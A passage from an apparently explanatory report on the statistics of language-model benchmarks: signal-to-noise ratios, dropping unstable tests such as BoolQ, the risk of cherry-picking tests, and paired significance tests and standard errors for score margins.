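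| Last five checkpoints of the middle model | 62.7, 63.1, 63.3, 62.9, 63.0 | 57, 63, 58, 62, 60 |
| Signal | 4 ÷ 63 = 0.063 | 12 ÷ 60 = 0.200 |
| Noise | 0.22 ÷ 63 = 0.0035 | 2.55 ÷ 60 = 0.042 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 17.9 | 4.7 |

Benchmark B spreads the models three times as far apart as A does, but its ratio is about a quarter of A's. The middle model comes third at every checkpoint on A, but on B it could come anywhere from second to fourth, depending on when its developer stopped training.

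The ratio has no natural cutoff. If ten models were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest and lowest would still be about three standard deviations apart, which gives a ratio of about 3. The range also tends to widen with more models. Evaluators can therefore compare ratios only between benchmarks they ran on the same models.

To test whether the ratio predicts anything useful, Heineman and colleagues collected results from 375 models on 30 benchmarks, according to the paper's abstract (the main text gives 465 models). The central experiment used models of several sizes, each trained on 25 datasets. For every pair of datasets, the researchers checked whether the small models ranked in the same order as models with a billion parameters. They call the share of pairs that agree "decision accuracy". Random guessing would give 50%.

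Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio had higher decision accuracy. The correlation was 0.79, so the ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks. Signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors. The correlation may be slightly inflated, because the researchers compared more than 20 measures of spread and adopted the one that predicted decision accuracy best. The exact choice wasn't critical, though, because the ordinary standard deviation (divided by the average) explained as much of the variation in that comparison as the chosen measure did, 57%. Several other measures explained less than 10%.

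The same ratio can also help an evaluator decide which parts of a benchmark to drop. Heineman and colleagues calculated it for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, then built a shorter test by adding subjects in order, starting with the highest ratio. A version with only 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test and improved decision accuracy by 2.6 points. For AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 machine-written questions, using only six subtasks improved decision accuracy by 5 points. The experiment appears to have used the same models to choose the subtasks and to test them, so some of the gain might not carry over to new models.

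They suspected that a low ratio could indicate faulty questions. In 20 MMLU subjects, at least 5% of the questions contain errors, and ten of those subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is only weak evidence, because we would expect an overlap of about seven by chance, and an overlap of ten or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

### Why Olmo 3 dropped BoolQ

The Allen Institute used this method to choose tests for developing its Olmo 3 base models. It measured noise over the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model, OLMo 2 13B, and signal over ten base models from other developers trained with about as much computing power. *Olmo 3* describes three changes made in response to the results. The developers replaced 1,000-question samples of some tests with the full sets where they could. They removed some tests, including BoolQ. After repeating the analysis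 for a later stage of training, they kept CruxEval but took it out of the average score.

CruxEval tests whether a model can predict what a piece of code will output, or which input would produce a given output. The developers considered this ability relevant and saw no other test that measured it, but the scores were too noisy to average with the rest. One very noisy test can make an average much noisier. Suppose nine tests each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a tenth has one of 5 points. If their errors are independent, the average of all ten has a standard deviation of 0.52 points, compared with 0.17 for the first nine alone.

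The problem with BoolQ was that the models usually swung between favouring "yes", the more common answer, and favouring "no". Clark and colleagues found that always answering "yes" scores about 62% on BoolQ, so always answering "no" must score about 38%. A model that understood nothing could therefore move by about 24 points between two checkpoints just by changing its preferred answer.

The swing is smaller for a model that can do most of the task, but it doesn't disappear. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly from the passage and gives the same default answer to the rest, and that the correct answer is "yes" for 62% of the rest. It scores 70 + 0.62 × 30 = 88.6% if its default is "yes" and 70 + 0.38 × 30 = 81.4% if its default is "no". The difference is 7.2 points, while independent guesses on 3,270 questions would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points. A longer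 test wouldn't reduce this difference, because changing the default changes all the uncertain answers together.

An evaluator could remove this swing without dropping the test by scoring the "yes" and "no" questions separately and averaging the two scores. A program that always gives the same answer would then get 50%, whichever answer it gave, and the better model would get 85% in both cases.

Heineman and colleagues' figures support the decision to act on BoolQ. Among models comparable to OLMo 2 13B, BoolQ had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.2, the lowest of any individual test, while MMLU had 7.5 and HellaSwag 17.8. When they used models with 60 million parameters to predict how the billion-parameter models would rank, BoolQ's decision accuracy was 50.4%.

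However, the ratio for the same test varies with model size. For SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations, it fell from 8.7 for models with about 1.5 billion parameters to 2.0 for those with 32 billion. For a 500-problem mathematics test, it rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion to 4.5 at 7 billion. MMLU's ratio was 14.5, 3.4, 7.5 and 5.2 at four increasing sizes. This irregular pattern suggests that the ratio is itself a rough estimate. A developer who drops a test while working on small models may want to restore it when working on larger ones.

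### Rules for Hindi and Portuguese tests

Developers working in languages with fewer established tests have used different rules. Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, describe how they chose tests for LilMoo, a Hindi model with 0.6 billion parameters. They tested it on ten Hindi benchmarks after roughly every 10 billion tokens of training and calculated three figures for each:

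- the mean absolute change, which is the average size of the change in score from one checkpoint to the next
- the average score divided by its standard deviation
- the rank correlation between the scores and the number of training steps, which is 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint

Fatimah and colleagues kept six tests, including Hindi versions of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and dropped four. One of the four involved classifying film reviews as positive, negative or neutral, and scores on it tended to fall as training went on. The choice seems to have involved some judgement. They kept MMLU even though they list it among the tests with erratic scores and LilMoo never got 5 points above chance on it. They also kept a test of physical common sense whose scores fluctuated noticeably, because the overall trend was strongly upward.

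In *Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026), an overlapping team building Portuguese models applied the same three measures to nine existing tests. They used checkpoints of Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B so that the results wouldn't depend on how their own models developed. Only three tests, all based on Brazilian exams, had both a score-to-deviation ratio above 4 and a rank correlation above 0.8. On some tests, the model didn't clearly beat the baseline until it had trained on between 755 billion and more than a trillion tokens.

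All nine tests required the model to write its answer, which is hard for a model early in training. Corrêa and colleagues therefore put together a new suite that relies mostly on probability scoring. It has an easy set for models trained on fewer than 200 billion tokens and a hard set for models trained on more than a trillion, when the hard tests become informative.

### Two ratios with the same name

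Both of these papers define the "signal-to-noise ratio" as the average score divided by its standard deviation. In *Signal and Noise*, by Heineman and colleagues, the numerator is instead the gap between models. The two ratios measure very different things, because an average score doesn't show whether the test can distinguish between models.

The standard deviation may differ too. If it covers all the checkpoints in a training run, as the descriptions suggest, steady improvement counts as noise. Suppose a model is scored on two tests at five checkpoints. On one, it improves from 30 to 50 in steps of 5. On the other, it stays near the chance level of 25, with scores of 25.2, 24.8, 25.1, 24.9 and 25.0. The first test has a much higher standard deviation because the model improved on it.

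| | Steady improvement | Stuck at chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change | 5.0 points | 0.25 points |
| Average ÷ standard deviation | 5.1 | 158 |
| Rank correlation with training steps | 1.0 | −0.3 |

The useless test looks much better on the first two measures, and only the rank correlation shows that it is useless. An evaluator who uses this ratio therefore has to check for progress separately, as both teams did.

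Madaan and colleagues also divide the average by the standard deviation, but they calculate it across the final scores of their ten retrained models. MMLU gets a ratio of 52 in their study, even though the models averaged 25.9% on it, barely above chance. MMLU gave the researchers almost no information about these models, so comparing the 52 with the 7.5 from Heineman and colleagues could misleadingly suggest that it had been far more informative for Madaan's models.

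### Do these rules suit finished chat models?

These rules measure noise during training, so a benchmark that looks noisy under them may still give stable scores for a finished chat model. Heineman and colleagues limit their conclusions to noise during training. They note that BoolQ scores vary a lot between checkpoints even though the benchmark's statistical noise is low.

A finished chat model might also prefer "yes" when it is unsure about a BoolQ question, but it would probably do so in every run, so its repeated scores could be very stable. The preference could still distort a comparison with a model that prefers "no". For multiple-choice tests, the noise in *Olmo 3*'s base-model analysis also leaves out random sampling, a major source of variation in chat models, because the harness scored these tests by probability.

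The Allen Institute chose its chat tests separately. It removed some tests that were saturated or noisy, but it also added GPQA, which had the highest run-to-run noise of the 14 tests it measured. On the logic of the signal-to-noise ratio, this was a reasonable choice. The ratio can be adapted to chat models by comparing the range between finished models with the standard deviation between repeated runs. *Olmo 3* reports scores for two versions of its own largest reasoning model and four rivals, which give the following results:

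| Test | Lowest and highest of six models | Average run-to-run standard deviation | Range ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.4% to 90.1% | 0.22 points | 21 |
| AGIEval | 88.1% to 92.2% | 0.43 points | 9 |
| GPQA | 56.7% to 67.4% | 1.48 points | 7 |

GPQA is far noisier than MMLU, but it also spreads the models more than twice as far apart. Its ratio of spread to noise is 7, not far below AGIEval's and well above the 2.5 that six equally good models would produce by chance. The ratios are approximate because the standard deviations are averages over 14 models. The spread is also only the gap between the best and worst models, so a high ratio wouldn't help anyone choose between the two Qwen 3 models that scored 67.3% and 67.4% on GPQA.

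### Alternatives to dropping a test

Adding questions is the most direct way to reduce noise. Under the earlier formula, going from a 1,000-question sample of MMLU to the full 14,042 would cut run-to-run noise by a factor of 3.7. Noise between checkpoints is harder to remove this way. Heineman and colleagues found that some benchmarks improved little beyond the first 1,000 questions. AutoBencher was the longest of the six benchmarks in that experiment and also the noisiest. Its full set had more noise than a 300-question sample of ARC-Easy.

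Madaan and colleagues tried removing questions instead, using methods developed for human exams. They looked for questions on which good models did no better than bad ones and removed up to 20% of each test. The gains were modest, partly because questions that separate weak models often fail to separate strong ones. They also tried 100-question versions of tests that other researchers had designed to save computing power. On HellaSwag, the shortened test raised the standard deviation between their ten models from 0.2 points to more than 2. In the worst case, a short test reversed 12% of pairwise comparisons among 70 models.

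For finished chat models, repeating an unstable benchmark is often better than dropping it. The programming test LiveCodeBench is in *Olmo 3*'s "very stable" band partly because each score averages ten attempts at every problem. If the attempts are independent, using only one per problem would raise the score's standard deviation from 0.29 points to about 0.9, similar to that of IFEval, which is in the "high variance" band. Averaging ten runs of GPQA would reduce its standard deviation from 1.48 points to 0.47 and move it into the "stable" band.

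Repeating a short test need not take much computing. Ten runs of all 448 GPQA questions require 4,480 replies, less than a third as many as one run of MMLU, though replies to hard questions tend to be longer. The amount of computing matters more when developers test many versions of a model. The Allen Institute spent between 10% and 20% of its computing budget on evaluation while working out how to train its 7-billion-parameter model.

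Developers with access to a model's probabilities can also replace right-or-wrong marks with a continuous score. Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer's text, adjusted for length. A model that becomes slightly more confident in the correct answer gets a better score, even if it still ranks another option first. For billion-parameter models, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 9.8 to 35.9 on MMLU and from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC-Challenge. When they used 150-million-parameter models to predict the larger ones, decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks. It rose from 83% to 95% on ARC-Challenge but fell from 69% to 66% on CommonsenseQA.

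Madaan and colleagues also found that continuous scores usually followed training progress more closely. On COPA, the rank correlation with training progress rose from 0.56 to 0.90. GSM8K was one of the exceptions, with a fall from 0.74 to 0.30. For chat models, continuous scores share a drawback with other forms of probability scoring, which is that they don't measure the reply a user would see.

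The last alternative is to recast lettered questions as completions, using the cloze format. Madaan and colleagues tested their ten models on MMLU in both formats, at 21 checkpoints each over 210 billion tokens of training:

| | Lettered options | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 25.9% | 37.5% |
| Standard deviation between the ten models | 0.57 points | 0.22 points |
| Rank correlation with training progress | 0.09 | 0.95 |

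The standard deviations are averages over all checkpoints. Scores with lettered options showed almost no learning, while the cloze scores rose steadily.

The cloze format loses its advantage later in training. When the researchers trained a model with 13 billion parameters for longer, its score with lettered options jumped after about 800 billion tokens and overtook its cloze score. The fully trained Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% with lettered options and 60.6% in cloze format. Scores in the two formats correlated at 0.92 across 70 models, so the cloze version is a good substitute early in training. A finished chat model can already handle lettered options, and switching to cloze would probably lower its score for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

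## Does dropping unstable tests make the comparison fairer or bias it?

Suppose two chat models take four tests, and the fourth is much less stable than the others. With these invented scores, the decision to keep or drop it determines which model comes out ahead:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 (unstable) | Average of all four | Average without test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82.0 | 74.5 | 68.0 | 51.0 | 68.9 | 74.8 |
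| Model B | 81.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 56.0 | 69.4 | 73.8 |

Model B leads by half a point on the full average, but model A leads by a point without test 4. Which average is fairer depends on why test 4 is unstable, what it covers, and whether the evaluator had already seen these scores when deciding whether to drop it.

### How a noisy test can decide a close ranking

The main argument for dropping is that a plain average counts an accidental five-point gap on one test as fully as a real one.

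Suppose one model is truly 0.3 points better than another on each of eight tests. On six of them, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.22 points, as MMLU scores did in *Olmo 3*. On the other two, the standard deviation is 1.48 points, as it was for GPQA. If the evaluator runs each test once per model, the worse model will have the higher average about 22% of the time. Dropping the two noisy tests reduces this to about 1%.

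But the example assumes that the better model has the same small lead on every test, and noisy tests can show larger differences, as GPQA did in *Olmo 3*. If the better model led by 3 points on each of the two noisy tests, the wrong model would have the higher average across all eight tests only about 0.5% of the time, and dropping the noisy two would not help.

Short tests also add more question-sampling noise, the uncertainty from having asked these questions rather than other equally good ones. In an equal-weight average, a test with a tenth as many questions as another contributes ten times as much of this variance, if scores on individual questions vary equally in both. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) gives an example with five small Qwen models scored on MMLU and GSM8K. GSM8K supplied 8.6% of the questions and about 91% of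 the variance.

Wang expects MMLU alone to be a better guide than a plain average of MMLU and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. That is reasonable if both tests measure the same ability, but dropping HumanEval would remove the more relevant test for someone choosing a coding assistant.

### What the remaining tests may miss

Models with similar averages can have quite different strengths. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared 15 open models by subject and found that 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Among pairs with similar overall scores, the median gap was 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points within a typical subject. Dropping the only science test may therefore change the ranking, even if that test was very noisy.

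Statistical rules can also remove one kind of content almost entirely. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), at least 95% of the systems passed each of 28 tasks, so those tasks did little to rank them. But 26 of the 28 were about resisting unsafe pressure or reporting misconduct. Deleting them would make the ranking reflect safety much less, so the paper suggests replacing them in a later version.

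### How much rankings depend on the choice of tests

In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues recalculated the rankings of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, using four tasks at a time. The 70 possible combinations produced six different winners. On another benchmark, Long Range Arena, leaving out a single task moved a model from outside the top three to first place and dropped the previous leader to third. The models predate the chatbot era, and the analysis doesn't separate real differences in ability from noise.

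*BenchScope* (2026) found something similar in a ranking of more than 4,500 newer models on six benchmarks. It removed MMLU-Pro, whose results correlated at 0.96 with those of BIG-Bench Hard, so the ranking should have lost little information. Only about 3% of model pairs changed order, but the leader dropped to fourth. Almost a third of the models also moved by more than 100 places, though in a list this crowded a small change in score can move a model that far.

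The ranking also depends on which benchmarks remain. The best set of four out of the six reversed about 3% of pairs relative to the full ranking, and the worst set reversed about 12%. *BenchScope* concludes that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than their weights do.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a set of tests to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. To measure each test's influence, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of its correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the expected gaps between models on that test without changing the models' order. Replacing all the answers has the same effect on the ranking as dropping the test.

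They then searched for the combination of replacements that changed the overall ranking most. Among the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six tests, the largest move was about 85 places. It was still about 45 places when every test had to keep at least half of its original answers. These are the worst cases the search found, so an evaluator who drops one test for an unrelated reason should usually see a much smaller change.

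Zhang and Hardt also found that rankings were more fragile when the tests disagreed more about which models were best. The correlation between disagreement and the share of pairs that could be reversed was 0.96. Dropping a test that agrees with the rest therefore usually changes the ranking little. Dropping one that disagrees can change it a lot, and may remove the only measure of a particular ability.

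A comparison can use fewer tasks without much distortion if those tasks still cover the same abilities. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* describes a shorter set of 40 tasks, five for each of the eight abilities it measures. This set put about 97% of pairs among 24 systems in the same order as the full set, using 17% of the runs.

### Finding the source of the instability

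In the opening example, suppose test 4 has 200 questions, and model A got 102 right while model B got 112. The evaluator should repeat the test and read the replies before dropping it.

**Both models may be about equally noisy.** If each model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 3, or 4.2 points, so the observed gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance. This noise doesn't favour either model, so an evaluator can fairly drop the test if the decision doesn't depend on which model is ahead. But averaging nine runs of each model would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 1.4 points and keep the subject in the comparison. Dropping the test makes most sense when those runs would cost too much and another test covers similar material.

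**Model A's low scores may come from unreadable replies.** In that case, the evaluator should correct any fault in the set-up and keep the test. Dropping it would throw away valid results for model B, and the same fault might still affect model A on the other three tests. Suppose a length limit cut off 12 of model A's replies, and model A gets 8 of those questions right when the limit is raised. Its score on test 4 rises to 55.0% and its four-test average rises to 69.9%, half a point above model B's average. Refusals and replies that never reach an answer should still score 0.

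**Model A's actual answers may change.** For example, it might get 96 questions right in one run and 108 in another, while model B gets 112 every time. The evaluator should keep the test, average several runs and report how much they vary. Dropping it would favour model A by removing evidence of its inconsistency. This inconsistency can be a lasting property of a model. Wang notes that distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another model, tend to be less consistent than other models with the same accuracy.

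How much the inconsistency matters depends on how the model is used. Someone who relies on a single answer to an important question may want to know that another attempt could give a different one. But variation can help when a user can check the answers. Wang gives the example of one model that has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt and another that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second scores higher, but with a reliable checker and enough attempts, the first would eventually solve every problem.

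### Choosing after seeing the results

Evaluators normally discover that a test is unstable by running it, so they often know which model is ahead before they decide what to drop. This gives them a lot of freedom to influence the comparison, even unintentionally.

Suppose two models are equally good and take two independent tests, so each model has a 50% chance of leading on either test. An evaluator who wants model A to win can drop any test on which it trails. This fails only if model A trails on both, which happens ½ × ½, or 25%, of the time. The evaluator can therefore make model A lead 75% of the time. If there are three tests and the evaluator can drop any two, this rises to 1 − (½)³, or 87.5%.

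An evaluator can still bias the comparison by choosing which tests to drop, even if only tests that really are noisy can be dropped. In the earlier set of six stable tests and two noisy ones, an evaluator who can drop either noisy test, both or neither can make a chosen model lead about 81% of the time when the models are equally good on all eight.

Researchers have demonstrated the same problem in other areas of machine learning:

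- Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, found that by reporting only four well-chosen datasets, a researcher could make 46% of the methods they studied look like the best and 77% look like one of the top three.
- *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared two standard methods on 66 datasets. One was better on average, but five selected datasets were enough to make the other look better.
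- *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) made a deliberately poor method look useful by reporting only 20 favourable datasets. It points out that outsiders can't tell whether researchers chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

These researchers had many datasets to choose from and were trying to mislead, so dropping one or two tests should usually have a smaller effect. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that companies publishing their own results can similarly leave out benchmarks on which their models did badly.

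Dropping individual questions carries the same risk. An evaluator might remove questions that a weak model gets right and a strong model gets wrong, assuming they are faulty. Wang warns that when run-to-run noise is high, evaluators can't reliably attribute it to particular questions.

Removing questions because a weaker model beat a stronger one on them can inflate the stronger model's lead. Suppose a test has 200 sound questions, and on each one the strong model has a 70% chance of being right and the weak model 60%. In a single run, the weak model will be right and the strong model wrong on about 36 questions (0.6 × 0.3 × 200). If the evaluator removes those 36, the strong model's score rises from 70% to 85% and the weak model's falls from 60% to 51%, so the lead grows from 10 points to 34. If both models took the remaining 164 questions again, the expected lead would be back to 10 points.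 Using many models and repeated runs to identify bad questions makes this mistake less likely.

### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct protection is to fix the rule before running the models, which scientists call preregistration. The rule should state how many runs to do, how to measure the noise, how much noise is too much and what to do about unreadable replies. However, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run a released model privately and register the "advance" plan afterwards. As the title suggests, the plan can instead apply to a model that hasn't been released, but then the evaluator has to wait for it.

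Another option is to choose the tests using one group of models and compare a different group. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) does this with individual questions. It uses models from half of the owners to find questions that don't unduly favour one family of models, fixes the question weights, and then scores the other half's models. It also builds shorter tests by removing questions at random, which shows how much the ranking would change just from having fewer questions.

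This approach requires results from many models, and evaluators can't use it to predict a problem that affects only one of the models being compared. Any fixed rule will also misclassify some tests. A stable test can look noisy over three runs, and the evaluator would then have to drop it or openly break the rule.

Evaluators can also publish the results with and without the dropped test, so that readers can see how much depends on the exclusion rule. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recommends something similar. When it removed the tasks its audit had flagged as faulty from five agent benchmarks, average scores rose on all five, and they rose more when it removed tasks with minor faults as well as major ones. The number of versions grows quickly, though, from four possible averages with two doubtful tests to 32 with five. And if the versions rank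 the models differently, as in the opening table, there is no clear winner.

The last option is to give noisy tests less weight. Wang suggests dividing the margin on each test by its standard error, which gives a z-score, and then combining the z-scores:

combined z = (sum of the z-scores) ÷ √(number of tests)

In the opening table, model A's margins are +1.0, +1.5, +0.5 and −5.0 points. If the standard errors of these margins are 1 point on the first three tests and 4 points on the unstable fourth test, the z-scores are 1.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.25. Their sum is 1.75, and dividing it by √4 gives a combined z-score of about 0.9. Without the fourth test, the combined z-score would be 3.0 ÷ √3, or about 1.7. Model A leads either way, but keeping the fourth test makes the evidence for its lead much weaker.

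A combined z-score is harder to interpret than an average because it measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the lead. A half-point lead on a very long test can count as much as a five-point lead on a short one. Wang's method also lets evaluators give more weight to the tests they consider important, but they need to set those weights in advance too. Otherwise, they could adjust the weights until their preferred model wins.

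## How large must a margin be before it shows that one model is better?

To combine tests by z-score, as Wang suggests, an evaluator needs the standard error of each margin. The values of 1 and 4 points in the worked example above were assumptions, and an evaluator has to calculate the real ones. They depend on the number of questions, the models' scores, and how often the two models get the same questions right or wrong.

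### The standard error of a score and of a difference

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that the test's writers could equally well have used. A model's true score is its average over the whole pool, and its score on the test is an estimate of that average. If each answer earns 0 or 1 and the questions are unrelated, a score of s (written as a fraction) on n questions has

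standard error = √( s × (1 − s) ÷ n )

A model that scores 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 198), or 2.8 points. If the model answered each question once, this figure includes run-to-run noise and question-sampling noise. Such estimates roughly follow a bell curve, so about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The model's 95% confidence interval is therefore 74.4% to 85.6%. A score of 88% on MMLU has a standard error of 0.27 points and an interval of only 87.5% to 88.5%.

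A margin between two models contains the errors in both scores. If each model answered its own independent sample of questions, the errors would combine like this:

standard error of the margin = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

For two models near 80% on GPQA Diamond, this gives 4.0 points. Their margin must exceed 1.96 × 4.0, or 7.9 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Two equally good models would produce a margin at least that large in only 5% of comparisons.

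Readers often check instead whether the two confidence intervals overlap. That check is too strict, because two intervals of ±5.6 points overlap until the margin reaches 11.1 points.

### Comparing the models question by question

The formula above suits two students who took different exams, one of which may have been easier. Two models that answer the same questions share the luck of an easy or hard selection. A paired comparison removes much of this luck by subtracting one model's mark from the other's on each question, which gives +1, 0 or −1. The standard error of the margin is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n. An equivalent formula uses the correlation r between the two models' marks:

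standard error of the margin = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

If the models tend to get the same questions right, r is positive and the margin's standard error is smaller. When each model's score has a standard error of 2.8 points, the margin's standard error is 2.8 points if r = 0.5, compared with 4.0 if r = 0.

Suppose two models answer each GPQA Diamond question once, with these invented results:

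| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 138 | 21 |
| **A wrong** | 9 | 30 |

Model A gets 159 questions right (80.3%) and model B gets 147 (74.2%), a margin of 6.1 points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 168 questions on which both models earned the same mark. Of the other 30, model A won 21 and model B won 9. If the models were equally good, each of these 30 would be like a fair coin toss, so the test calculates

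z = (21 − 9) ÷ √(21 + 9) = 2.19

This is above 1.96, so the margin is significant. The exact coin-toss calculation leads to the same conclusion, since a split of 21 to 9, or a more uneven one in either direction, would occur in 4.3% of comparisons between equally good models. This percentage is the p-value, not the probability that model B is really as good as model A. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that uses the exact calculation when the models disagree on fewer than 25 questions and an approximation otherwise.

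An evaluator with only the two totals would have missed this result, because the unpaired standard error of 4.2 points gives a z-score of 1.4.

The same totals can also be much weaker evidence that one model is better. Suppose only model A was right on 45 questions and only model B was right on 33. The scores would still be 80.3% and 74.2%, but z would fall to 12 ÷ √78, or 1.36, and the exact p-value would rise to about 21%. The models disagree more often here, so a 12-question lead is more likely to occur by chance.

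McNemar's test needs one mark per question from each model. An evaluator with several runs should first average each model's marks on each question, then use the paired standard error. Repeated answers to the same question should not be counted as separate questions. Zhou had five runs on 99 programming problems, and treating the 495 results as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

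### A rule of thumb for published scores

Developers often publish only total scores, so outsiders can't calculate the paired standard error directly. Wang measured it for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most tests, the standard error of a margin is about the same as that of a single score. The formula gives this result when the correlation between the two models' marks is about 0.5.

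The rule makes it easy to estimate the margin needed for significance when each model answers every question once:

| Test | Assumed score | Standard error of one score | Margin needed, by Wang's rule | Margin needed without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (198 questions) | 80% | 2.8 points | 5.6 points | 7.9 points |
| GPQA, full set (448) | 80% | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| BoolQ (3,270) | 88% | 0.57 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
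| MMLU (14,042) | 88% | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The rule has exceptions. When two models score close to chance on a test such as MMLU, they are mostly guessing, and one model's lucky guesses are mostly unrelated to the other's. Wang found that the noise is then closer to the unpaired figure. Two models can also get unusually different questions wrong, which would be visible only in the question-by-question results.

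### Related questions

These formulas assume that the questions are unrelated. DROP, the reading test that Hugging Face removed from its leaderboard, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about different passages.

Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors. For each pair of questions about the same passage, the method multiplies the two marks' distances from the average score. If both marks are above average or both are below, the product is positive. Adding up these products gives

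clustered variance = ordinary variance + (sum of the products ÷ n²)

where each pair counts twice, once in each order. The clustered standard error is the square root of the result.

On DROP, the correction roughly tripled the standard error for Anthropic's models, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 unrelated ones. It multiplied the standard error by 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and by 1.1 on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage.

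Those ratios are for single scores. In a paired comparison, the evaluator applies the same correction to the differences between the models' scores on each question. Some of the clustering should cancel if both models do badly on the same passages, but it won't if only one does. Wang's rule of thumb doesn't include this correction, so it could greatly understate the margin needed on a test like DROP. Most questions in MMLU and GPQA stand alone, so the problem should be much smaller there.

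### What repeated runs can remove

The variance of a margin has a question-sampling part and a run-to-run part for each model. If each model answers every question K times, then

variance of the margin = ( Q + R_A ÷ K + R_B ÷ K ) ÷ n

Here R_A and R_B are the two models' average run-to-run variances per question, and Q measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question. K divides only R_A and R_B because more runs provide no information about questions outside the test. A larger n reduces the contribution of all three terms.

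Repeating runs helps more when Q, the variance from differences between questions, is small, and pairing can make Q small. Suppose a model scores 80%, and its chance of success varies across questions according to a pattern that Wang found fits real results well. The total variance per question is 0.16, with 0.08 from run-to-run noise and 0.08 from differences between questions. Even unlimited runs would remove only the first half of the variance in this model's own score, reducing its standard error by 29%.

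Suppose a second model has the same chance of success as the first on each question. When we subtract one model's score from the other's, the question parts of the variance cancel, while the run-to-run parts add up to 0.16. Averaging over unlimited runs could remove all of this noise. The total of 0.16 also equals the variance of a single score, which explains the rule of thumb. Real models differ somewhat in which questions are hard for them, so some question-sampling noise remains.

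Wang's measurements agree with this picture. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, the run-to-run noise in a paired comparison was usually larger than the question-sampling noise. On 500 mathematics problems, the question-sampling standard error was typically less than half the run-to-run one. For two models scoring about 50% on HumanEval, Wang gives these approximate requirements:

| Method | Margin needed |
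|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

Unlimited runs would have narrowed Zhou's confidence intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the typical model. That looks less encouraging, but the intervals are for single models, so differences in difficulty between problems don't cancel. Zhou also used a temperature of 0.3, which usually produces less run-to-run noise. On a code-prediction test, Wang found that most of the noise came from question sampling at a temperature of 0.2 and from run-to-run variation at 0.8, although the total was about the same.

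### How small a gap can a test detect?

A margin of 5.6 points is significant on GPQA Diamond, but a model with a true lead of 5.6 points would reach that threshold only about half the time. Chance is as likely to lower the observed margin as to raise it. Miller therefore recommends calculating the minimum detectable difference before running a test. This is the smallest true gap that the test would reveal with a chosen probability, typically 80%:

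minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √( ( Q + R_A ÷ K + R_B ÷ K ) ÷ n )

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. For two models near 80% on GPQA Diamond, the rule of thumb gives a standard error of 2.8 points, so the true gap would need to be 2.80 × 2.8, or about 8 points.

Miller's own example also has 198 questions, but its hypothetical models are less predictable (each has a run-to-run variance of 1/6 per question) and agree less often (Q is 1/9). Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

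The value of 1/9 for Q appears to be a slip. Miller assumes that each model's expected marks have a variance of 1/12 across questions and that the two models' expected marks have a correlation of 0.5. Q should then be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12, which is 1/12. With that value, ten answers per question lower the minimum detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points, and even unlimited runs would leave it at 5.7 points. The benefit of repetition and its limit are similar with either value of Q.

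Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap if there is no run-to-run noise, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The corrected Q would reduce the 969 to about 730.

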